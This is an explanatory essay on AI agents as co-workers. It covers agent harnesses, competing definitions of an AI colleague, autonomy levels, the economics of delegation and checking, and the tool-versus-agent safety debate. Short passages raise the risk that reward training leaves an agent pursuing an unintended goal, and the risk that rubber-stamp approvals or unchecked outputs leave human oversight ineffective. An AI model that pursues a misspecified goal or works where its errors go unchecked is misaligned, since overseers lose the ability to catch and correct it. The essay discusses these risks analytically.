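# AI agents as co-workers: the economic incentives to build them and the forecasts of when they will arrive

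## What an AI agent is and what would count as a co-worker

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with software tools, so that it takes many steps toward a goal without a person directing each one. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, is trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to follow instructions. By itself it only produces text, but when it has a web browser, a file system and a way to run code, some of that text can set off actions.

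OpenAI released its first agent, Operator, in January 2025. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes it as using a web browser the way a person does, by typing, clicking and scrolling. OpenAI released Codex, an agent for programming, in May. Anthropic already had a programming agent, Claude Code, and in January 2026 it released Claude Cowork, which it described as "Claude Code for the rest of your work". The software developer Simon Willison had argued for some time that Claude Code was really a general agent, because code and typed commands can do almost anything a computer can do (*First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general agent*, 2026).

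People in the industry describe AI colleagues as "virtual collaborators" or "remote workers", and they predict when these will arrive and invest large sums in them. A system could fit one description years before it fits another, so a forecast means little without knowing which description the forecaster has in mind.

### How the loop works

An ordinary program, which developers call a harness or scaffold, connects the model to its tools. The harness sends the model the goal and a list of tools. The model writes a plan and then a tool call, a short instruction in a fixed format that names a tool and its inputs, for example to open a file or run code. The harness runs the tool, adds the result to the record of the task and sends the whole record back to the model, which then writes its next call. This repeats until the model returns a final answer, the budget runs out or a person stops it.

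A chatbot, by contrast, answers a question in a single pass and gets no feedback on whether the answer worked. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats this feedback as the main difference between chatbots and agents. If an agent tries to open a file that does not exist, it receives an error message and can look elsewhere on the next call. The loop also lets mistakes carry over from one step to the next. In early agents, one badly formatted call or missed result could derail the entire run.

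Everything the model uses at a given step has to fit into its context window, its working memory. Developers measure the window in tokens, pieces of text that average a little less than an English word. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) traces the window's growth from about 2,000 tokens in GPT-3 to more than a million in Gemini 1.5 Pro. A long task can still fill it, and then the harness must drop or summarise older material. When the task ends, the window's contents are lost unless something has saved them. Zhang and colleagues therefore emphasise a persistent workspace, where files and logs survive from one task to the next, and "skills", reusable procedures that an agent can load for similar jobs.

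Tokens are also the unit of cost. Aschenbrenner converted them into human working time by assuming that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute and works 40 hours a week. At that rate, a few hundred tokens correspond to a few minutes of thought, tens of thousands to half a working day, hundreds of thousands to a working week, and millions to several months. The conversion covers only what the model writes, and an agent reads far more than it writes. Suppose that each step adds 1,000 tokens to the record. After 200 steps the record holds 200,000 tokens, but the model has processed about 20 million because it rereads the growing record at every step. Providers usually charge less for text that the model has just processed, which reduces the cost of rereading but doesn't eliminate it.

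None of this produced useful agents until the training changed. Aschenbrenner observed that in 2024 a model working alone for long would go off course or get stuck. He plausibly attributed this to a lack of examples. The internet holds almost no text in which somebody records a month of work with all the reasoning and corrected errors, so a model that learns by imitating text has little to imitate. Reinforcement learning does not depend on such records. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the kinds of steps that led to high scores more likely. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO expects major AI breakthrough, plans to launch "virtual collaborators"* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at Davos in January 2025 that a model trained this way "starts to think and reflect more", even though nobody adds reasoning as a separate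 method. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that improvements were increasingly coming from work done after a model's initial training.

The training method needs a score that is easy to compute. Code can be scored by running tests, and a sum by checking the answer. Judgement tasks, such as choosing which research project to pursue, have no such score, because only an expert or later events can settle how good the choice was. We should therefore expect agents to be strongest at work a computer can mark, which is roughly what has happened. Even a computable score is incomplete. Hadfield and Koh compare it to an employment contract, which can never cover every circumstance. A developer who rewards an agent for meeting a specified target cannot be sure what the agent has learned to pursue.

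### The same task, delegated and assisted

Spoke, a property developer in Toronto, wants to be able to message an agent and ask it to "look through these invoices, match them to the budget, flag anything weird". Products of this type already exist. In one of them, Claude Cowork, the user picks a folder and the agent can read, change and create files inside it (VCU, *Anthropic's Claude Cowork*, 2026).

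Suppose a finance manager has a folder of 140 supplier invoices, an export from the ledger and a bank statement. She gives the agent a goal (match every invoice to a payment and list what does not match) and a limit (do not pay anyone or write to any supplier). The agent lists the files, opens a few to check their layout, and writes a short program to extract the supplier, date and amount from each one. The program fails on some scanned pages, so the agent reads the error and switches to a text-recognition tool for those. It then matches 121 invoices to payments by supplier and amount, leaving 19. It checks the bank statement again and finds that 11 of these were paid in three combined transfers. Five are duplicates under other file names, and two are not yet due. The last one has a different bank account number from the supplier's earlier invoices. The change could be innocent or fraudulent,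 and nothing in the folder shows which, so the agent asks the manager, who telephones the supplier. The agent then writes up the reconciliation, checks that the totals agree with the ledger and returns two files.

The manager could get the same result by using the same model as an assistant. She would ask for a formula, paste it into her spreadsheet, notice that the scanned invoices had come out blank, ask what to do, try the suggestion, sort the leftovers herself and ask why three transfers matched nothing. Even if every answer were excellent, she would have to decide on each step, carry it out and bring the result back to the model, which would take up her afternoon. When she delegates the work to an agent, her part is limited to the instructions, one telephone call and a decision at the end to accept or reject the work.

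That decision is harder than it looks because matching totals rule out many errors but not all of them. An agent could mix up two invoices for the same amount, and the books would still balance.

### Five descriptions of an AI co-worker

The word "agent" has no standard meaning. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares the definitions used by the two leading developers. OpenAI defines agents by outcome, as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic defines them by mechanism, as models that "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". The agent in the invoice example meets both definitions. Descriptions of a co-worker add further requirements, which vary from one description to another.

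The oldest definition comes from OpenAI's charter, which The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) covered when it appeared that April. The charter defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition covers the whole economy but not how a system fits into a team, whether it remembers last week or what it costs. It also leaves "most" unexplained. Most tasks, most hours and most wages would give three different thresholds, and physical work counts toward all of them. OpenAI's leaders have since distanced the company somewhat from the obvious reading. According to TechRadar's *Entirely automating everything is not the future we want*, Sam Altman and the chief scientist Jakub Pachocki now describe the aim as helping people make better decisions, though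 their list of priorities begins with an automated AI researcher.

Aschenbrenner instead defined the agent by its role in a company. His "drop-in remote worker" is an agent that "joins your company, is onboarded like a new human hire", exchanges messages with colleagues, uses the company's software and can spend weeks completing a project on its own. He thought that to get there, models needed a way to absorb a company's background knowledge, the ability to work coherently for much longer, and the ability to use a computer as a person does. The term "drop-in" also implies an economic advantage, because a firm could replace a remote employee with such an agent while hardly changing its workflows, whereas it has to rebuild them around weaker systems.

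Amodei's "virtual collaborator" is more modest. At Davos he described a workplace assistant that writes and tests code, drafts documents, talks to co-workers and, as The Decoder quotes him, "checks in with you every once in a while". He kept this relationship between worker and boss in *The Adolescence of Technology*, which describes a much stronger system he calls "powerful AI". It would take on tasks of hours, days or weeks as a smart employee does, "asking for clarification as necessary". But he also requires it to be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. A person can be a good colleague without that, so the two passages should not count as one definition.

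*AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025), also considers price. It follows a fictional company called OpenBrain month by month. The chapter "The Cheap Remote Worker" describes Agent-3-mini, a model that is ten times cheaper than the company's best and "still better than the typical OpenBrain employee". OpenBrain is a leading AI company, so this is a high bar for skill, and the low price makes the model practical for remote work in general.

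The most recent of the five is also the most limited. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick (2026), a professor of entrepreneurship who writes about using AI, tests Anthropic's newest model against a working definition of AGI as an AI "as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" that people can do with a computer. He says this definition leaves out most actual jobs, since using a computer is only one part of them. He concludes that the model "almost" meets it, and calls the result jagged AGI because the model matches experts on many tasks but falls well short on others that seem no harder.

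One of Mollick's trials shows how his definition differs from the others. He told the model to start a business that would earn him at least $20,000 a year for no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It screened 22 ideas and chose a newsletter telling equipment sales staff which park and water projects local governments were funding, then read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments to fill the first issues. Mollick would have been impressed if a team of his MBA students had produced the plan. He stopped the trial before launch, partly because he feared customers would get poor value for their money, and he doubts that an AI can yet run a company consistently on its own. The model did expert work on the plan, but it is unknown whether it could have done the job of running the business.

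### Ranking agents by what is left to the human

All five descriptions mix up how capable a system is with how much freedom it has. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) separates the two. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent's designers intend it to operate without the user's involvement, and names each of its five levels after the user's remaining role. It illustrates the levels with a single request, for a report on the economic effects of generative AI, and changes only the user's role while keeping the model and tools the same. The same comparison can be made with the invoices.

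| Level | User's role | The invoice task at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The manager does the matching and calls on the agent for a formula or a lookup |
| 2 | Collaborator | They divide the work; the manager edits the plan and can take over any part |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads, and asks how she wants to treat part-payments |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone until it meets a locked file or an action that needs her consent |
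| 5 | Observer | The agent finishes by itself; she can read the log or switch it off |

Scales like this go back to a ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work, and the car industry has its own for self-driving. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading the risk of agents that companies build for themselves, adopts the five levels, with stricter controls at each higher level.

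On this view, an agent's level of autonomy is separate from its capability. A very capable agent may be at level 2 because its owner wants to see every step, while a simple program that does sums in the background may be at level 5. OpenAI's internal scale of AI progress measures capability instead. Hadfield and Koh report that its third stage is a system that can spend several days taking actions for a user, and its fifth is one that can do the work of an organisation. Feng and colleagues suggest measuring autonomy by letting an agent try a set of tasks without help, then adding human involvement one level at a time until it reaches the required success rate. The agent's level is determined by the least involvement it needs to reach that rate.

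They also point to a weakness of level 4, where most delegation would fall. People who approve one request after another stop reading them, so their approval protects nobody, even though a human is still formally in charge.

### What a co-worker would have to do

Taken together, the descriptions and the scale yield six requirements, and a system can meet them in almost any combination.

Task length gets the most attention. It can mean how long a model works or how long a person would take to do the same work, and the two are easy to confuse. Mollick (2026), in *What it feels like to work with Mythos*, used the first measure, reporting that an earlier version of Anthropic's Fable model would work for up to a dozen hours on specifications several pages long. By September he was using the second. Mollick (2026), in *The Overhang*, judged that the best models could reliably do weeks' worth of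 human work "when properly guided and harnessed". That condition matters as much as the task length, because somebody has to do the guiding, and Aschenbrenner's remote worker was supposed to manage without much of it.

Reliability is a separate matter, because small failure rates compound over long tasks. An agent that has a 99% chance of getting each step right, and never repairs an error, will complete a 100-step task without errors only about 37% of the time. Agents do repair errors, which is much of the purpose of the loop, but they have to detect them first. Mollick asked a model for an online version of a famously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Checks found no major factual errors, but the first version was joyless and the second was a children's game, and the model didn't identify either problem until he complained. He was not sure whether to blame the model's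 taste or his own instructions.

An agent also needs context, meaning what a firm's staff know but have never written down for a newcomer. Aschenbrenner compared GPT-4 to a bright recruit five minutes after arrival, who is not much use yet but will be very useful in a month. He expected a very long context window to solve this, and it may do so for knowledge in documents and message archives. An agent has to ask people for the rest. In a remark that Willison (2026) reposted in August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that many employees there connect their ChatGPT to the company's messaging system, and that their colleagues "really don't like" it when somebody's ChatGPT contacts them for help, even with work they would gladly do if the person asked. This is only one remark about one company, but if people resent such requests even at OpenAI, there is little reason to assume that staff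 at other kinds of firms, such as insurers, will welcome them.

An agent that learns on the job should handle its tenth set of invoices better than its first. It can partly do this by saving notes and procedures to files, as Zhang and colleagues propose. Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine a stronger kind of learning, in which the developer updates the model with new training every day. Forecasters disagree about how much of a job depends on the stronger kind.

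An agent needs to ask for approval often enough to avoid mistakes such as paying a fraudulent invoice, but not so often that it becomes an assistant again. In the business trial, the model rightly asked for permission before sending public-records requests to local governments. Feng and colleagues still list knowing when to ask as an open problem, because telling an agent to seek approval for consequential actions only helps if it can reliably identify them.

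No improvement in the model can satisfy the last requirement. An employee who approves a bad payment can lose a bonus or a job and may end up in court, but an agent has nothing to lose, so some person or company must answer for what it does. Courts have yet to settle how ordinary tort law applies to agents. The European policy institute interface argues that responsibility should pass from users to developers once an agent's autonomy leaves the user little control, and cites British law on self-driving vehicles as a model. Until the law is settled, a firm that delegates work to an agent either keeps the liability or has to negotiate over it.

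### Three hard cases

An agent might complete a programming task that would take a skilled engineer a week, then retain nothing from it. This agent could still be Amodei's virtual collaborator, as long as it checks in along the way. It could not be Aschenbrenner's remote worker, because he wanted something that is more useful after a month in the company than on its first day, and this agent starts every task without any memory of earlier ones. A firm might fix this by having the agent write notes for its successor, though whether that counts as onboarding depends on how good the notes are. Memory doesn't matter for the charter's definition or Mollick's, which depend on how the agent does at all the other kinds of work.

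A customer-support bot that resolves most of the tickets in one narrow job meets OpenAI's definition of an agent, but it fails all five descriptions of a co-worker because it couldn't move to another department. Yet a company with 500 support staff might change its hiring more because of this bot than because of the brilliant programmer with no memory. An AI system can reduce a company's payroll without the breadth that the co-worker descriptions require.

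The case of one person supervising twenty agents is harder to classify, because the test now applies to the person and the agents together. *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, by the programmer Addy Osmani, describes the top of its scale as "management by exception", in which the system hands out the work and the human steps in when something goes wrong. Whether one person can supervise twenty agents depends on how often each needs attention. If each needs ten minutes every two hours, one person can supervise at most twelve. For one person to supervise twenty, each agent must need those ten minutes no more than once every three hours and twenty minutes. Agents that can work this way fit Amodei's description comfortably, and Aschenbrenner's too, because human staff also have managers. They may not fit the charter's wording, because it is debatable whether a system with a full-time supervisor is "highly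 autonomous".

| Description | Week-long coder, no memory | Narrow support bot | Twenty agents, one supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI charter | Fails: one kind of work | Fails | Unclear: how autonomous? |
| Drop-in remote worker | Fails: never gets past its first day | Fails | Passes, if they absorb context |
| Virtual collaborator | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Cheap remote worker | Passes for coding, if cheap | Fails, though cheap | Depends on cost, supervisor included |
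| Jagged AGI | One success among the many it needs | Fails | Passes if each task reaches expert level |

### Arrival, and the difference between a task and a job

"Arrival" is ambiguous too. It could mean that a model can do a co-worker's work (capability), that customers can buy it (release), or that firms rely on it (adoption). In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario *AI 2027*, capability precedes release by months. The fictional company OpenBrain is using Agent-2 for its own research in January 2027, but by May it has released neither that model nor its successor. The public gets Agent-3-mini in July. Even after release, some people cannot afford to use a system. The education writer Stephen Downes (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a commentary on Mollick's article of the same name, found the demonstrations convincing but could not repeat them because he could not afford to run the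 model for more than a few minutes at a time.

Forecasters disagree about how long adoption will take after release. Aschenbrenner expected the drop-in worker to spread fast, perhaps overtaking weaker systems that firms were still struggling to install, although he allowed that regulation or social choice could slow adoption in medicine and law. His argument holds only if firms can use the worker with little integration. In *AI 2027*, firms still need help after the cheap remote worker goes on sale, and consultants who integrate AI do better than ever. That seems the safer guess, because even with a more capable model, firms need time to settle access rights, approval rules and liability.

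Firms also tend to adopt agents task by task, and a job is more than its tasks. Spoke lists nearly forty steps in one part of a development manager's job, getting a rezoning application through Toronto's planning department. Most of them are requests, fees, file names, reminders and checks that the consultants' reports use the same unit count. He bets that within a year an agent will handle these like "an extremely diligent junior development manager". He leaves to people the meetings with councillors and neighbours, the negotiations with city staff, the legal questions and the decisions about how tall to build. Even if an agent took over nine-tenths of the steps on that list, the firm would still need a development manager. It would need fewer of them for each project, and Spoke expects the number of projects to grow much faster than the number of staff.

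## What a delegated task is worth, after checking and errors

When a firm hands a task to an agent, its employees still have to explain the task, check the result and fix any errors. Delegation is worthwhile only if this costs less than doing the task by hand, which depends mostly on how often the agent succeeds and how long a person takes to check its work.

### The buyer's case

The case for buying agents when assistants are already on sale rests on four premises.

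1. A person has to read, judge and carry out whatever an assistant suggests, so human attention limits how much an assistant can help.
2. Delegating a whole task frees most of that attention.
3. Many agents can run at once, so one person's attention can cover far more work.
4. Firms spend far more on wages than on software, so they can save far more by handing over work than by improving their tools.

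The work that only the employee can do limits how much an assistant can speed her up. If two hours of an eight-hour task consist of deciding, copying and pasting that only she can do, an assistant that did everything else instantly would make her four times as fast, and no improvement in the AI could make her faster. Speed may be the wrong measure, though, since an assistant also lets people do work at which they would otherwise fail. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) includes this benefit in a mathematical model of office work. In the model, an employee who can solve 20% of the problems she meets more than quadruples her output with a free AI that can solve 85% of them, while a colleague who could already solve 80% gains very little. But each employee still works on one problem at a time, so she can never solve more than one per unit of her time.

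The claim that delegation frees attention is shakier, because the attention may move from doing to checking. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, point out that the first AI products to become popular produced chat, images and short pieces of code, which a person can verify in seconds. But someone who receives a forty-page market analysis may have to repeat half the research before relying on it. The best defence of the claim is that delegation still frees most of the attention on checkable tasks, such as code that comes with tests, even though it doesn't on many judgement tasks.

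Checking also limits how many agents one person can use. Catalini and colleagues observe that a manager may be able to judge one agent's output but lack the hours to judge the output of a hundred. Some reply that she needs to check only the exceptions, as managers of people do. This works when failures are easy to detect, such as a program that crashes or an invoice that matches nothing, but she would miss errors that show no sign of trouble.

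US employers pay far more in wages than private firms invest in software. Wages and salaries ran at an annual rate of $13.55 trillion in the third quarter of 2026, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Compensation of Employees* (2026). In the fourth quarter of 2025, private firms were investing $782 billion a year in software, according to the bureau's *Private fixed investment* (2026), and wages were about 17 times as large. The software figure leaves out some spending, including the government's, so the ratio of wages to all software spending is lower. If agents took over work worth 6% of the wage bill, that work would be worth as much as private firms invest in software.

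The wage bill is a rough guide to what buyers of AI agents might save, but a poor guide to what developers will earn. Much of it pays for work that nobody can do at a computer. More fundamentally, an employer who pays an accountant $60 an hour will not pay an agent the same if a rival agent costs $2, so the buyer benefits from the lower price. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect AI agents to have less pricing power than human agents because anyone who owns the software can copy it at almost no cost. However, they think customers may pay more when the stakes are high if extra computing improves an agent's performance.

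### When delegation pays

A single condition brings these costs together. Delegating a task is cheaper than doing it oneself when

**w·h > c + w(b + k) + (1 − p)·w·r + q·L**

The left side is the cost of doing the work by hand. The right side is the sum of the cost of running the AI, the time spent briefing and checking, and the expected costs of redoing failed work and of unnoticed errors.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
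|---|---|---|
| w | Hourly cost of the employee | $60 |
| h | Hours to do the task oneself | 8 |
| c | Cost of the AI run | $15 |
| b | Hours of briefing | 0.5 |
| k | Hours of checking | 1 |
| p | Chance that the agent succeeds | 50% or 90% |
| r | Hours to redo a failure | 8 |
| q | Chance of an unnoticed error | 0 or 2% |
| L | Cost of an unnoticed error | $10,000 |

The values are illustrative, but the wage is realistic for skilled office work. In June 2026, private employers paid an average of $54.00 per hour worked for full-time employees, including benefits, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026).

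| How the firm does the task | Expected cost | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | $480 | – |
| With an assistant that saves a quarter of the time | $360 plus the assistant's price | $120 less that price |
| Agent, 50% success | $345 | $135 |
| Agent, 90% success | $153 | $327 |
| Agent, 50% success, 2% chance of an unnoticed error | $545 | Loss of $65 |
| Agent, 90% success, 2% chance of an unnoticed error | $353 | $127 |

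An agent that fails half the time is still worth using here, though it saves only slightly more than a modest assistant. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time saves more than twice as much as the weaker agent. The unnoticed error adds $200 to the cost of using either agent, so the weaker one loses money and the stronger one saves only $7 more than the assistant, before counting the assistant's own price. This comparison is a little unfair to agents, because people working by hand or with an assistant also make mistakes. Strictly, q should count only the extra risk from delegating.

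The price of the AI run matters little compared with its reliability and the time spent checking its work. A free run would save the firm $15, whereas cutting half an hour of checking would save $30 and raising the success rate by ten points would save $48. At 90% success, and with no unnoticed errors, delegation would still save money if the run cost twenty times as much, but not if checking took seven hours. A developer that improves reliability or shortens checking can therefore charge more and still leave the customer better off.

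On the same numbers, the employee's time limits what she can gain from running many agents at once. At a 90% success rate, each task takes her 2.3 hours on average, counting half an hour of briefing, an hour of checking and a one-in-ten chance of eight hours' rework. She can handle about three and a half tasks in an eight-hour day, whether she has five agents or five hundred. At a 50% success rate, she can handle fewer than one and a half.

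The chance that a task contains an unnoticed error depends on both the agent's success rate and the time spent checking. If checkers miss 4% of an agent's failures, an agent that succeeds half the time leaves unnoticed errors in 2% of tasks, and one that succeeds 90% of the time leaves them in 0.4%. If each unnoticed error costs $10,000, the expected loss per task falls from $200 to $40. At that cost, an extra $60 hour of checking is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of an unnoticed error by more than 0.6 percentage points. If an error costs $1 million, almost any extra hour is worthwhile, and the checker may end up redoing the work.

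Rework can be cheaper than in the example, since a failed attempt often leaves something usable. If half of the attempt is usable, r falls to four hours and the weaker agent's cost drops from $345 to $225.

Briefing an agent takes more effort when it must learn more about what its user wants. Shahidi and colleagues compare selling a house with buying one. A seller mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, and can say so in a sentence. A buyer may care about the commute, schools, layout, light and dozens of other things, some of which she has never put into words. They expect this difference to predict where people adopt agents first. Unstated preferences also make the agent's work harder to check, because an agent can't report that it ignored a preference it was never told about.

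### Checking as the scarce input

Catalini and colleagues extend this reasoning from a single task to a whole economy. They rank all tasks from 0 to 1 by how hard they are to automate. Automating task *i* costs *i*/K, where K is computing power combined with accumulated knowledge. Checking it costs w·t/S, where w is the checker's wage, S is the checker's experience, and t is the time it takes to find out whether the result was good. That time is milliseconds for an error that stops a program from compiling and years for a venture capital investment.

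Firms automate a task when doing so costs less than the wage, and can afford to check it when checking costs less than a fixed budget. These two conditions divide tasks into four groups.

| | Affordable to check | Too costly to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | "Safe Industrial Zone": agents do the work and people verify it | "Runaway Risk Zone": agents do the work and nobody verifies it |
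| **Costly to automate** | "Human Artisan Zone" | "Pure Tacit Zone" |

Their main result is that the share of tasks agents can do cheaply grows with K until it reaches 100%, while the share people can afford to check does not depend on K. Suppose agents can cheaply do 30% of tasks and people can afford to check 40%. If K doubles, agents can cheaply do 60%, but people can still afford to check only 40%, so at least a fifth of all tasks would be cheap to automate but too expensive to check.

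Hiring better checkers may not help. An expert who works twice as fast as a novice but charges three times as much an hour makes each check 50% more expensive. Catalini and colleagues also expect experts to become scarcer, because people become experts by doing the routine work that firms now hand to agents. Each correction an expert makes can also serve as training data for the next model, which helps automate the expert's job.

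They argue that firms will often go ahead without checking, and the delegation condition shows why. A firm includes in L only the losses it bears itself. If customers or the public bear nine-tenths of a $10,000 error, the firm's expected cost from errors is $20 instead of the full $200. Delegating to the 50% agent then appears to cost $365 and looks profitable, although the true cost is $545. A rule that made the firm pay for the whole error would also lead it to spend more on checking, which is one reason the unsettled law of liability for agents matters to the economics.

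One AI can check another's work, but Catalini and colleagues argue that two systems trained on similar data have similar blind spots. If two checkers each miss 10% of errors, only 1% of errors get past both when their misses are independent, but 10% do when both miss the same ones. Shared blind spots are less of a problem when the second check works differently from the first, for example by running the code or comparing a total with the bank's records.

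All of this is theory, and the central result, that human checking is scarce, follows almost directly from the assumptions. The core version of the model lets K grow without limit while holding wages and checking budgets fixed. It also counts any check a computer can do as execution, so "verification" means only the checks that computers can't do. The model does not try to estimate how much checking that leaves or how fast the amount shrinks, which are empirical questions. Catalini and colleagues say that better monitoring tools could shorten t, and that practice in simulations could replace some of the experience juniors lose.

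### Who gains when agents can work alone

Ide and Talamàs study what happens to firms and wages when AI can take on work itself instead of only giving advice. They start from an older theory in which firms exist to protect their experts' time. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, said of his job in 1924, "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions."

In the model each person has one unit of time and a level of knowledge z between 0 and 1. Every piece of work comes with a problem of unknown difficulty, and a person with knowledge z can solve a fraction z of such problems. A worker who gets stuck can ask a more knowledgeable "solver", who loses a fraction t of her time to each request whether or not she knows the answer. One solver can therefore support n workers, where

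**n = 1 / (t(1 − z))**

More reliable workers need less help, so each expert can support more of them. If each request takes half of an expert's time, she can support about 3.5 workers who solve 42.5% of their problems alone, or about 13 who solve 85%.

Ide and Talamàs add AI agents to this economy, all with the same knowledge. Firms rent them in a competitive market, and computing is so plentiful that human time is the scarce input. Ide and Talamàs also assume there is always more work than people and agents can do, which rules out unemployment. In an extension without that assumption, everyone who knows less than the AI becomes unemployed.

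The results depend on whether the AI is autonomous. An autonomous agent can do the work of a worker or a solver. If its knowledge only matches an ordinary worker's, it takes over routine work and moves some people into problem-solving. The top experts gain because they can supervise cheap agents. The least knowledgeable people lose if the AI is weak enough, because the best experts work with agents instead and less able solvers help these people. If the AI's knowledge matches a solver's, the least knowledgeable gain as well, because they get good advice cheaply. People whose knowledge equals the AI's always lose, since they compete with a machine that rents for exactly what it could produce alone.

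A non-autonomous AI can only give advice and doesn't compete for routine work, so the least knowledgeable people gain more from it than from an autonomous AI, while the most knowledgeable gain less. Balsinde's *Introducing AI Agents*, a summary of a talk by Talamàs, explains that help is worth most to people who often get stuck. Total output is higher with autonomous AI, because computing that can only give advice sits idle when nobody asks for any. A government that banned autonomous agents to protect the lowest earners would therefore reduce total output.

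The evidence fits the model loosely. Ide and Talamàs cite a study of a customer-support centre in which an AI assistant helped less-skilled staff much more than experienced ones, as the model predicts for AI that only advises. They also cite a study of job advertisements that found fewer entry-level office jobs and more executive ones after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, which they read as a sign that firms already saw AI as a basic co-worker. That is a stretch, because ChatGPT could not carry out a task on its own in 2022, and other things changed in the job market at the same time.

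The more serious gap for a buyer today is that agents in this model can always tell when they are stuck. They never hand in a wrong answer that looks right, so nobody spends time checking, and k and q are both zero. Suppose instead that the solver must also check every result, and that each check takes a tenth of her time. She could then support fewer than six agents that solve 85% of their problems, instead of 13. Even if the agents solved everything, she could support at most ten. Better agents still help, but without quicker checking the experts' advantage grows much more slowly than Ide and Talamàs suggest.

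### Work that nobody does yet

The delegation condition compares an agent with a person doing the same task. But many tasks go undone because they aren't worth anyone's time. Shahidi and colleagues think these tasks may matter more than the ones agents take over from people.

If a task is worth $250 to a firm but would cost $480 to do by hand, the firm leaves it undone. Delegating it to an agent costs $105, including the run, the briefing and the checking. If the agent succeeds 90% of the time, and the firm gives up after a failure with no further loss, the expected gain is $120. Even at 50% success, it is $20. Low-stakes tasks that cost little to delegate can therefore be good uses for agents that are too unreliable for important work. The value of these tasks isn't limited by what firms currently spend on wages, because no one was being paid to do them.

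*The Coasean Singularity?* contains no equations. It builds on Ronald Coase's 1937 argument that firms exist partly because markets are expensive to use, since someone has to learn prices, negotiate, and write and enforce contracts. Shahidi and colleagues assume that agents will be able to do this work faithfully and at very low cost, and conclude that firms will revise their decisions about what to make and what to buy.

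It is less clear whether agents would lead companies to outsource more work or less. A company that handles its own invoices because comparing outside suppliers takes a week might outsource them once an agent can collect thirty quotes overnight. But the same agent could also process the invoices, so the company wouldn't need a supplier. In a September 2025 draft, Shahidi and colleagues set aside AI's effect on the cost of producing goods and services, and without it the theory can't be used to predict which change would be larger.

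Delegating tasks to agents won't necessarily make everyone better off. Agents could save buyers from bad contracts and long searches, but sellers might respond by making their prices harder to compare. An agent can also write a tailored cover letter for almost nothing, so job applicants send many more of them, and employers have to spend more time finding the right candidate. The delegation condition looks very favorable for the applicant because the employer does most of the checking.

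## Whether tools could serve the market as well as agents

The delegation condition shows when a firm gains by handing over a task, but a developer could still choose to sell systems that only advise. Researchers who worry about advanced AI debated that choice long before agents were on sale, because systems that only advise looked much safer. Their dispute is about whether such systems could compete with agents.

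### Karnofsky's tool AI

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the best-known case for tools in 2012 in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He objected that the institute, a charity that studied the dangers of advanced AI, assumed such an AI would act in the world to maximise some goal. Most software doesn't work that way. Google Maps, for example, scores the possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver is free to ignore.

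On Karnofsky's account, tools and agents both begin by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given the data they have. A tool then explains the result to a person, while an agent carries out the action. Programmers can usually separate the calculation from what follows it, so he expected that even a very intelligent system could run as a tool and be "extraordinarily useful but far more safe".

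But this separation also makes tools easy to convert into agents. If an agent differs from a tool only in its last instruction, anyone who controls the tool can change that instruction. A harness does roughly this to a language model when it runs the commands the model writes. Karnofsky considered the objection that people would build agents to outrun their rivals. He replied that such people would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety out of "shortsighted greed", and that the remedy was security measures to stop them. In practice, people usually use agents for more ordinary reasons, as when a finance manager wants her invoices matched by lunchtime.

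He also acknowledged that a tool could gradually gain autonomy in collecting data, as its developers removed human review steps that had proved unnecessary. A firm that removed review steps from its invoice processing in the same way would end up with an agent without deciding to adopt one.

### Gwern's two claims

The standard reply is *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the independent researcher Gwern Branwen. It makes one claim about economics and another about intelligence, and the evidence for the two differs.

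The economic claim is that agents are more useful than tools because they don't wait for anyone. Requiring a person to approve each decision slows down a trading program, as it would an assistant, and a competitor that skips this step will trade first. People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where humans play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked among the program's suggestions. By about 2007, according to Gwern, wins increasingly came from human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick.

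Chess and trading give quick, unambiguous scores. A trading firm can measure what a person adds and remove them from the process if they add nothing. A firm that commissions a market analysis gets no such score, and the person who slows the work down may be the only one who would notice that it is wrong. The economic case for agents is therefore stronger for tasks whose results can be checked than for tasks that depend on judgement. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may delay agents, "but the pressure will always be there". He also doubts that tools stay safe, because people check a tool less as they come to trust it.

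He also claims that acting makes a system more intelligent, and that even a buyer who only wants good answers should therefore prefer an agent. Choosing training data is a simple example. Suppose a program has to find a threshold between 0 and 1, where examples below it are labelled "no" and examples above it "yes". If the program learns from random examples, it needs roughly 1/ε of them to locate the threshold to within ε. If it can choose its examples, it can ask about the midpoint, discard half the range and repeat, which takes about log₂(1/ε) questions. For an accuracy of one part in a thousand, that means ten questions instead of about a thousand.

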